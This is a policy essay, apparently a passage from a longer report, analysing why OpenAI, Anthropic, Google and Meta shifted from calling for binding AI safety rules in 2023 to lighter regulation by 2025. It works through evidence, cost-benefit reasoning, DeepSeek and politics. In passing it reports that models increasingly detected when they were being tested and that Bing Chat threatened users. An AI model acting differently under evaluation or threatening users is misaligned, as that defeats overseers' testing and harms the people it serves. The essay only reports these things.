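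| Anthropic | 80.0% | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | 23 | – | – |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20 | – | – |

Small gaps between companies' scores mean little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements. Some of the promises were also very vague. Meta earned a point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

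The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, but that is impossible if, as they report, 11 companies scored zero and none of the others got full marks.) Meta scored zero, but the promise covered only unreleased weights and Meta gives away the weights of its main models, so the score may reflect its business model more than its security.

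A zero on any indicator means the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have run the same tests anyway. Even so, they count against the harshest version of the critics' case, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which had asked for the strictest rules, published the most evidence of keeping their voluntary promises. A company can publish such evidence, however, and still oppose a law that would enforce those promises.

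### Why the conditions do not explain 2025

A request for regulation that depends on a capability threshold should become more urgent as models approach that threshold. Altman dropped his request while he expected AGI within four years and Anthropic was reporting that its newest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons work.

Even if he thought that no model had crossed the threshold yet, companies would need a licence before developing one that did. The agency would therefore have to exist before the first such model, with staff, standards and tests in place.

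The threshold was also vague from the start, and a company can always say that it has not reached a threshold it never exactly defined. The Washington Times (2023) described Altman as reluctant when Ossoff pressed him to define the threshold.

The conditional reading fits Anthropic even less well. Amodei had wanted tests for each new and more powerful model, and restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. When that deadline arrived, Anthropic was asking for disclosure instead.

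Continued support for testing doesn't show that little changed either. Even if the voluntary tests OpenAI offered in 2025 were identical to the ones Altman had wanted in 2023, a company could have ignored the results. The tone had also changed. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi found that senators and witnesses hardly mentioned catastrophic risk at the May 2025 hearing.

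### Why anyone would volunteer for a licence

Critics who say OpenAI opposed binding rules all along have to explain why its chief executive asked the Senate for an agency that could shut the company down. Corporate Europe Observatory suggests that talk of existential risk gave companies political access, let them appear virtuous by making promises about the distant future, and drew attention away from present harms.

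That may explain the talk of risk, but Altman didn't need to go as far as proposing licences. He could have opposed a new agency, as Montgomery did, or stopped at registration. Several senators were interested in his proposal, so he was also taking some risk that Congress would act on it.

A better answer is that the licences Altman requested would have placed little immediate burden on OpenAI, though the request was not necessarily insincere. He could believe in licences for very powerful models and also know that OpenAI would not need one for some time. This would explain why he asked for licences in 2023 and why the idea became less attractive as such models came closer. But it would also mean that his position changed once the burden became real. Another possibility is that he wanted licences because they would hold back smaller rivals. In that case OpenAI was not resisting regulation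 in 2023, and the critics would have to explain why it began to.

The critics have hardly any evidence about Anthropic from this period. The Future of Life Institute found no public information about Anthropic lobbying over the AI Act, but it lists efforts by the other three companies to weaken the Act. Anthropic was young and small at the time, so the lack of evidence may be only because it had few lobbyists in Brussels.

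### What did change

Google's shift looks much smaller in the European documents. In 2023 it was already opposing disclosure of copyrighted training data and outside vetting of the most capable models in Brussels, and its 2025 complaints about trade secrets and "regulatory checkpoints" continued that opposition. Meta's refusal to sign the European code also looks less like a break with the past, because Meta had already written 134 pages of objections to the law behind the code.

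The view that little changed fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well. Altman did ask for licences in the Senate, although OpenAI's private lobbying suggests his request was narrower than it sounded. He later stopped asking for them, and Amodei stopped calling for tests that a model must pass. Those are the main changes that still need an explanation.

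## The view that new evidence changed their minds

Altman explained his change of position to senators in May 2025 by saying he had learned more about how the world works. If he meant that literally, the change doesn't require a hidden motive. A lot had happened in AI since his 2023 testimony, and people sometimes should change their minds when they learn something new.

A leader could have learned about three separate matters: how dangerous the models are, how burdensome rules are, and how close rivals are, especially foreign ones that an American rule would not bind. A leader who discovered that models were more dangerous than he thought could still reasonably want fewer rules if he also learned that rules were more burdensome or rivals were closer.

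### What the leaders said they had learned

Altman relied on experience to judge how dangerous AI was. In May 2025, when more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that OpenAI was "very proud of our safety record on the whole", though it had not been perfect. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published that March, the interviewer brought up GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. Altman agreed that the company had been "too conservative in the past", but thought some caution was reasonable when nobody knew the risks.

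To illustrate the burden of regulation, he pointed to Europe, where OpenAI launched some products months late. OpenAI also cited competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. DeepSeek published the model's weights and reported training costs far below American ones. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. In its March submission to the White House, quoted by GZERO Media, OpenAI said DeepSeek showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

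Most of these reasons come from Altman and OpenAI. Hassabis and Zuckerberg had never asked for licences, so they had less of a change to explain. Amodei later said he had learned that rigid safety requirements can waste most of a company's compliance effort.

### How support for a rule can fall while danger rises

Some simple arithmetic shows when such reasons would be good ones. A rule is worth having if

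chance of disaster × harm × share of that harm the rule prevents > cost of the rule.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the chance of one in the next few years is 1% as of 2023, and a licensing law would prevent half the expected harm. The law's expected benefit is then 1% × $10 trillion × 50%, or $50 billion, so it is worth having if it costs $30 billion in delay and paperwork. Now suppose that by 2025 the chance of disaster has doubled to 2%.

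| Invented case | Chance of disaster | Share prevented | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 50% | $50 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| 2025, only the danger changes | 2% | 50% | $100 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| 2025, foreign models escape the rule | 2% | 10% | $20 billion | $30 billion | No |
| 2025, delay costs more | 2% | 50% | $100 billion | $120 billion | No |

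In the last two cases, a sensible person would drop the rule even though the danger had doubled. So it is not enough for a critic to show that models became more dangerous and that Altman asked for less regulation.

But the other changes have to be large. If the chance of disaster is 2% and the law still costs $30 billion, it is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than 15% of the expected harm. If it would prevent half of the harm from the models it covers, it would stop being worthwhile only if models it doesn't cover accounted for more than 70% of the danger, or if its cost more than tripled.

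The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that a rule could increase the danger by slowing careful developers and letting a careless one take the lead. It also leaves out the information a rule could produce, which could be useful even if the rule prevented nothing directly. The answer also depends on the kind of rule. Compulsory outside testing costs less than a licensing law, so the same numbers might justify it even if they don't justify licensing.

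### Whether the models looked less dangerous

In 2023, Altman worried about AI manipulating voters. Many countries held elections in 2024, and Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. This gave people who had expected large numbers of persuasive fakes reason to worry less.

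A clean record is much weaker evidence about rare disasters involving more capable models. When Altman cited OpenAI's record at the TED conference in April 2025, the host, Chris Anderson, objected that "track record isn't the issue", because the technology's power was growing so fast. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman accepted that the stakes were rising, but replied that releasing models step by step lets a company learn to make them safe while the stakes are still fairly low.

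*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this kind of reassurance to the confidence that grew from the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. According to the paper, those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Even if every flight had carried the same risk, nine successes could not have ruled out a 28% chance of disaster per flight at the usual 95% confidence level. Risk is harder to estimate from past frontier models, because each new model differs from the last.

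The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

Meanwhile, the companies' own tests gave them more reason to worry about biological weapons. In February 2025, before its submission to the White House, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to have that ability soon.

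On 22 May, two weeks after Altman's testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection of the model's weights. Anthropic designed them for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models.

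OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out long tasks. It treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the agent could give such help.

Outside experts saw the same trend. In the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a group led by Bengio noted that a major developer had raised its rating of its best model's biological weapons risk from low to medium. In an update that October, the group wrote that several developers had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. The second full report, in February 2026, repeated this finding. It also found that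 testing had become less reliable because models could more often detect that they were being tested, which weakens the case for pre-release approval.

A law would matter most for developers that were less careful than Anthropic and OpenAI. At those two companies, the new safeguards may have worked well enough that a law would have added little, as a defender of this view could argue.

It is hard, then, to argue that leaders stopped asking for strict rules because the danger had decreased. Altman did not quite say so. At TED he still expected models that people could misuse "in big ways", and he called AI agents the most consequential safety challenge OpenAI had faced. He also expected AGI within the presidential term. By September 2026 he was saying that close work with government safety institutes would become more important as models grew more capable, according to Axios' *Altman raises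 stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The same reasoning would have supported stronger oversight in 2025.

### How good the evidence on cost was

Some AI products did launch later in Europe. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. Meta brought its AI assistant to Europe in March 2025, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked it in June 2024 to delay training on users' posts.

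But these examples provide little evidence about the burden of safety approval. Meta's delay was about personal data. At the May hearing Senator Lummis also blamed the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for limiting Europeans' access to the best models. The examples are a fair warning about broad laws whose application to AI is unclear, but they don't show how long a government would need to check whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

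The American and British AI safety institutes had tested o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, and this work is better evidence about testing than the delay to Sora. OpenAI told the Senate that its partnership with the American institute had been "constructive", and mentioned no delays in its answer. However, the institutes had no power to block a release, so their work doesn't show how a dispute over a failed test would have affected one.

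Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, partly by reducing uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research on this question is about environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Environmental rules are very different from rules for frontier AI, so Abiri's evidence on cost is not much more direct than Altman's.

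Altman gave another reason at TED, when Anderson asked whether he still believed in a licensing agency. "I have learned more about how the government works," he said, and he no longer thought the agency was quite the right proposal. He did not say what he had learned. If he meant that a new agency would be slow and short of experts, that would be a sensible reason to expect licensing to be more burdensome and less effective than he had thought. It would also be consistent with his continued support for external safety testing of very advanced models, perhaps under a framework that the companies designed themselves.

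### DeepSeek and the American lead

There was much better evidence that Chinese developers were close behind. Abiri cites figures showing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. At the May hearing, Altman said America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and Lummis put the lead at about six months. Senator Schmitt suggested a lead of two to six months for language models and perhaps a couple of years for chips.

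A short lead has less obvious implications for regulation. If America is six months ahead, an approval process that takes six months could use up the whole lead. Abiri argues instead that an advantage that disappears within months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. His argument is persuasive unless a brief lead can be turned into a lasting one. Altman thought it could, telling Schmitt that companies with popular products learn from their users and keep improving, which makes them hard to catch. He admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit", meaning that the argument suited his business.

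R1 also raised the problem of models beyond the reach of American regulation. No American regulator could withdraw a licence from DeepSeek or recall weights that people had already downloaded. Altman made a similar point to Stratechery, saying that AI was going to spread everywhere and asking who would care whether OpenAI's model or somebody else's did something bad. He added that he still wanted OpenAI to be as responsible as it could.

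This is the best argument that licensing would prevent less harm than seemed likely in 2023. But Altman also told the senators that the best models were American. If so, dangerous abilities would probably appear first in models that an American rule covered. The rule would then give people some months before others caught up, which might be enough time to prepare defences, but not to remove the danger.

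Chinese developers also faced rules. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found that China required model registration, labels on AI-generated content and whistleblower protection, while the United States had enacted none of the three. China's rules would not stop someone abroad from misusing R1, but they make it less accurate to describe a regulated America racing an unregulated rival.

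The leaders also disagreed about what R1 meant. In an essay at the end of January, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the general fall in prices. He concluded that export controls on chips had become more important. Zuckerberg told investors that the news had strengthened Meta's commitment to open models. The companies that Meyer compared in March all knew about R1 but gave the White House different advice on regulation and China. R1 may have influenced all of them, but it does not explain why OpenAI in particular wanted lighter rules.

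Altman played down DeepSeek's importance. When Cruz asked how big a deal it was, he answered, "Not a huge deal." He had told Anderson in April that its launch did not seem to have affected ChatGPT's growth. He told Stratechery it was "a good wake-up call", but the lessons he drew were about products, namely that OpenAI should offer free users better models and let people see more of a model's reasoning. In its submission to the White House, OpenAI gave DeepSeek's R1 model more weight than Altman did in public.

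### How much evidence a regulator should wait for

Altman's worry about premature standards is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence of harm a government needs before it acts.

The call for evidence first became prominent in the fight over SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position, arguing that policies that commit a government heavily should rest on strong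 evidence of the risk they address.

Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals that a government could pursue without first deciding which risks are real, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

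Casper and colleagues also consider two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to even the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

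The second answer is better than the first. A company that already tests its models may still find it expensive to document the tests in the form a regulator wants, as Amodei's experience with compliance suggests. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is believable, but the same claim would be less believable for all 15 goals together.

Their case is weaker when they question motives. They compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and point out that five of the 17 people who wrote Bommasani's article had business ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

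Bommasani's group was also less opposed to process rules than this criticism implies. It had already called for a registry and incident reporting in its original article, though without saying what regulators should do about either. In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group wrote in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about substantive rules, and those wary of such rules have a reasonable case, because a licensing agency would have to deny licenses based on tests that even their designers did not fully trust.

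When the possible harm is a pandemic, proof might come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted burdensome safeguards when they could not rule out a danger, which is a lower standard of evidence than Newsom or Casado asked legislators to meet.

Uncertainty could justify giving up on licences, which are substantive rules, but not opposing disclosure or letting compulsory audits drop, because disclosure and audits would reduce the uncertainty. Anthropic's support for a transparency law in 2025 is therefore fairly consistent with the view that evidence drove the change, although the company no longer asked for compulsory outside checks. Google's resistance to broad disclosure duties and OpenAI's preference for purely voluntary testing are not consistent with that view.

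### Which came first, the evidence or the position

DeepSeek's R1 model gave OpenAI a new argument for its position on regulation, but the company had largely reached that position before R1 came out. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, five months before R1. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1, it published an "Economic Blueprint" that proposed a voluntary route for companies to test their models with the government. OpenAI (2025) described its March proposals as building on that document.

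Altman also knew about the burdens of European regulation and competition with China before the second hearing. Italy's data protection authority had forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, shortly before he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He raised competition with China at that Senate hearing and criticised the EU's draft law about a week later. He may have come to take these problems more seriously by the second hearing.

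Altman's own statements changed later than his company's, and in stages. Quartz reported that in September 2024 he told Oprah Winfrey the government should work out how to test AI systems for safety "like we do for aircraft or new medicines". Regulators can keep both off the market. By April 2025 he had given up on the licensing agency, and in May he called heavy-handed prior approval disastrous.

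In the March interview with Stratechery, Altman said that most of the regulation OpenAI had called for was a standard of safety testing for the very best models, and that he still thought this was "good policy". But he increasingly believed that most of the world disagreed, and he did not expect governments to adopt it. He found this "a little bit scary", but said OpenAI would "play on the field in front of us".

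## The view that politics changed what they asked for

Altman came close to giving a political explanation of his own change when he said that OpenAI would "play on the field in front of us". Amodei did much the same in 2026, when he wrote that milder measures had felt like all that was possible. If they meant it, neither man needed to learn anything new about AI to ask for less. Officials wanted something different in 2025, and the leaders asked for what they might get.

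### Altman's two audiences

The best evidence for this view is the contrast between the two Senate hearings at which Altman testified.

| | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Commerce Committee |
| Chair | Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Ted Cruz, Republican |
| Title | "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation" |
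| Question about government permission | Lindsey Graham: should these tools need a licence? | Cruz: how harmful would prior approval be? |
| Altman's answer | Yes | "Disastrous" |

Blumenthal described his hearing as the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. The Senate Commerce Committee said Cruz's hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation (*Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, Goldman (2025) described the senators at Cruz's hearing as largely friendly and deferential.

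After the 2025 hearing, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, wrote that the senators mainly discussed how to rein in AI while Biden was in office and how to build it out in Trump's second term, and that Altman switched his position. This is a fair summary of both hearings.

Altman agreed with senators who drew opposite lessons from the history of the internet. In 2023 Senator Richard Durbin told him that the government had once stayed out of the way of online platforms, and that he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. "Me, either," Altman replied, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Two years later Cruz credited light regulation in the 1990s with making America rich, and Altman said he wanted what had happened with the internet to happen again. Each time Altman chose the view that suited the senator who had just spoken, though a person can believe both that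 the internet boom was good for the country and that social media harmed children.

Some evidence from 2023 also counts against this reading. Altman raised licensing in his opening statement, before anyone asked about it. Blumenthal's opening remarks had called for compulsory testing, disclosure and access for independent researchers, but not for licences. Altman then gave his fullest version of the plan to Kennedy, a Republican who had just asked the witnesses to assume that Congress might rush into rules that hurt the technology. A proposal for a new agency with the power to shut down Altman's own company seems unlikely to have been an attempt to please a sceptic. However, Blumenthal thanked the companies for meeting senators privately, so Altman may already have known that some senators would welcome the idea.

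The divide did not follow party lines in 2023 either. Pillsbury lists Graham, a Republican, alongside the Democrats Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. By 2025 Schatz, a Democrat, was assuring Cruz that nobody on his side wanted European-style approval.

Two hearings before different committees are a small sample, and a committee responsible for commerce will naturally ask more about growth. But the Commerce Committee had itself changed since 2024, when Maria Cantwell was its chair and it approved several AI bills that later stalled. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, one bill would have authorised the AI Safety Institute to develop standards and another would have created a certification system. Cruz now seemed to oppose all such measures, and told the committee that "standards" was often a code word for regulation.

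### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

The White House had changed course even faster. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered officials to produce a plan for American leadership in AI within 180 days.

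Company leaders had been courting Trump since the election. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described visits, dinners and pledges of money by technology chiefs, including Altman and Zuckerberg. "In this term, everybody wants to be my friend," Trump said. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, who had publicly attacked Trump nine years earlier, gave $1 million of his own money to the inaugural fund and said he had changed his perspective on him. The day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres.

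In February Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a line Abiri quotes. Vance also said that when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. After that, an executive who asked the administration for licences, as Altman had in 2023, could expect it to suspect him of trying to shut out competitors.

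The same month, the White House asked for comments on its plan. Axios described a government moving from a risk-averse approach to "full-throttle acceleration", and Platformer noted that officials had already made clear which ideas they would support and which they were likely to forbid. The companies' 2023 and 2025 filings also differ partly because they answered different questions. In 2023 the Commerce Department had asked how to hold AI systems accountable, while in 2025 the White House asked which policies would strengthen America's position and keep burdensome requirements from hindering companies.

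Companies also had reasons largely unrelated to AI safety to stay on good terms with the administration. The Justice Department was pursuing an antitrust case against Google, and the Federal Trade Commission took Meta to trial that spring. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reported that companies were already trying to use political favour to end such cases. It also pointed to the risks of being out of favour, citing an investigation into an AI non-profit that Cruz opened in April 2025. The institute regarded the investigation as part of a Republican campaign against groups that wanted laws like SB 1047.

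The best-known account of the change is the New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*, published in March. It reported that technology leaders had spent just over two years asking Washington to regulate them, and that some had reversed course since the election. They wanted relief from state laws and copyright claims, as well as federal data, easier access to energy, tax breaks and grants. The newspaper wrote that Trump had "enabled" the shift.

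"Emboldened" and "enabled" suggest that the companies already wanted fewer rules and now dare to say so, rather than that they changed their minds. A company that adapts may have wanted stricter rules all along but sees no point in asking for them, which is how Altman described himself to Stratechery. The election could have led either kind of company to submit the same filing, so the filings alone don't show which happened. CTech's *AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations*, a summary of the newspaper's report, also listed profit and fear of foreign rivals among the companies' motives, and concluded that their top priority was to keep their market dominance.

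The administration published its Action Plan on 23 July, and Trump signed three executive orders with it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* summarises the orders as clearing the way for infrastructure, opposing "woke AI" and promoting exports of American AI. The companies had asked for help with both infrastructure and exports. By November, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described the administration and technology lobbyists as pushing together for Congress to block state laws. Companies also spent heavily on lobbying and election campaigns. They were therefore helping to shape the politics as well as adjusting to it.

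Politics elsewhere had moved in the same direction, which gives some support to Altman's impression that most of the world no longer wanted compulsory testing. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech* reported that European officials were shifting their message from safety to investment and innovation.

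By June 2026, the Trump administration had moved from a hands-off policy to case-by-case intervention, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that companies and officials were praising each other's cooperation after OpenAI and Anthropic had obtained the government's go-ahead before releasing their newest models widely.

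### How a race with China changes the argument

Much of the political language of 2025 was about China. Cruz told his committee that the country leading in AI would shape the global order of the century, and that America therefore "has to beat China". He then presented a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". He said that regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", could not be allowed to choke innovation.

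A safety rule normally means paperwork, staff time and a later launch. Once AI becomes a race for world leadership, every delay also raises the chance of losing to an authoritarian rival by some unknown amount. That loss would be so great that even a tiny increase in its likelihood can seem to outweigh the rule's benefits. Supporters of a rule must then show that it will not help China, and opponents no longer have to show that it would do much harm.

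Abiri calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that the national security benefit of each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight could reduce. He argues that this belief assumes that a lead in AI will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. The evidence on the first two assumptions is mixed, and his argument adds most on the third.

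He tests that assumption over three periods. In the near term he expects the main dangers to be cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, and argues that deregulation removes the checks that would limit them. He thinks models could later guide even modestly funded groups through making a biological weapon. In the long term he fears that competing countries will release systems that nobody can control. Since capabilities spread quickly, a country that drops its safeguards may end up supplying its enemies. If its rival reasons the same way, both drop their safeguards and become less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation" in his title.

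This argument is most convincing for biological weapons, because a pathogen released by anyone could reach both countries, and less convincing for military uses, where falling behind is itself dangerous. Abiri also overstates his case when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the release of uncontrollable systems. Companies might still take precautions for their own reasons, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with biological risks in 2025.

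The companies argue in their defence that it matters who builds the technology the world uses. Digital Journal reported that OpenAI told the White House American AI needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". At the May hearing, Altman warned that models trained on equipment from an untrusted country might contain back doors or corrupted data. Brad Smith of Microsoft said that 78% of the world's people live outside China and the United States, and that the Chinese company Huawei had shown with 5G mobile networks that whoever reaches those customers first is hard to replace.

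Smith's point is a serious answer to Abiri's doubts about how long a lead can last. Even if Chinese models catch up in ability within months, countries that have built their hospitals and government services around American systems may not switch. But this is a reason to export quickly, and it has little bearing on whether developers should have to test their models for dangerous abilities first. Smith also said that America had to win the rest of the world's trust, which reliable outside testing might help it do.

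The companies also used the argument well beyond safety rules. OpenAI applied it to copyright, and according to the AI Now Institute, Google was preparing to argue in its antitrust case that breaking up the company would harm national security. The argument may be true, but it deserves some suspicion because it supports so many things the companies already wanted.

In 2023 Graham and Altman treated competition with China as a reason to extend AI rules to other countries, but by 2025 Altman was using it mainly as a reason to be careful about having rules at all. Graham told Altman in 2023 that an international body would never get AI right if it did nothing about China, and Altman answered that some set of controls had to have global effect. Altman told Durbin that America could probably lead in setting international standards because it had power over the companies and the supply of chips.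 He also said in his opening statement that American leadership was critical, a few sentences after proposing licences.

### Whether voters had moved too

Surveys show little change in the public's concern about AI, so the leaders do not appear to have been following public opinion. When Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited in August 2023 and 50% were in June 2025. In another Pew survey, from August 2024, 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

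In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, around the time of Altman's second hearing, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. About one in ten preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Large majorities of both parties' supporters chose the rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank very concerned about American competitiveness, so the sponsor is unlikely to have designed the question to produce this answer.

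People can tell a pollster that they want safety rules without caring enough to vote on the issue. "Rules for AI safety" could also mean anything from labels to licences, so the surveys do not show that voters wanted what Altman proposed in 2023. They do show that officials' positions on regulation changed while the public's did not, and that the companies' requests changed in the same direction as the officials' positions.

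Not all Republican officials had turned against AI regulation. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described growing nervousness on the right as the ten-year ban on state AI laws approached a vote, and nearly every Republican senator then voted to remove it. Meta and Microsoft had still made the ban a priority. If they were following anyone, it was the White House and the congressional leadership more than the party as a whole.

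### The fight over SB 1047

The main objection to the political explanation is that the companies were fighting a safety law before Trump won. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Democrats held both the White House and the governor's office in California. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

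- write a safety and security protocol before training, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them;
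- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill left the judgement to the developer, and the attorney general could take the developer to court for making it carelessly. It did not require a licence or official approval before a model's release. It was still much stricter than SB 53, mainly because it required audits and imposed a legal duty of care. Independent audits were one of the three things Altman had asked Kennedy for.

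The early, tougher version of the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the agency and the perjury penalty, and left a small board to update the thresholds and issue guidance. The amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care, and largely stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Cruz's later comparison with a motor vehicle office for registering AI models fits the original bill better than the one the legislature passed.

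Meta wrote to Wiener in June, arguing that the bill would discourage companies from publishing model weights because a developer might be liable for what others later did with its model. It also objected that the bill relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. The liability risk was a real problem for Meta's business. The amendments reduced it by making anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for the new version, but a cheaper modification could still have exposed the original developer to liability. Google also raised objections and proposed substantial changes.

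Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to disaster, rather than enforce detailed safety practices before any harm occurred. A year earlier, Amodei had asked the Senate to keep models off the market until they passed safety tests, so Anthropic had begun backing away from pre-release enforcement well before the election. After the amendments, which met many of Anthropic's requests, Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute describes this as waffling, which is a little unfair, because Anthropic had said what it wanted changed and softened its position when it got much of it.

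In a letter to Wiener the same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would threaten California's growth, slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. He also argued that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks of frontier models, because those risks concerned national security. Wiener replied that the law would apply to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by leaving. OpenAI wrote after the amendments became public, so it was objecting to the milder bill.

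Prominent Democrats opposed the bill too. Eight Democratic members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, told Newsom they were very concerned about its effect on California's "innovation economy", and Nancy Pelosi called it ill-informed. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

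The AI Now Institute points out that in fifteen months Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against what the institute calls a "minor safety provision". "Minor" understates the bill, which would have created a new legal duty and compulsory audits. Still, the timing counts against the view that Trump's victory changed the companies' minds, because by the time he won, three of the four had objected to a binding safety law without endorsing even its milder version.

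A defender of the political explanation can answer that politics had begun to change before the election. Andreessen Horowitz's founders endorsed Trump in July 2024, and Lofgren's letter came six days before OpenAI's. In October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech that the institute reads as an early sign that the government was becoming an enabler of the AI industry. But Meta had written to Wiener in June, before any of this, and the institute believes that industry pressed first and Democratic legislators then followed its lead. The dates fit that account better for Meta than for OpenAI.

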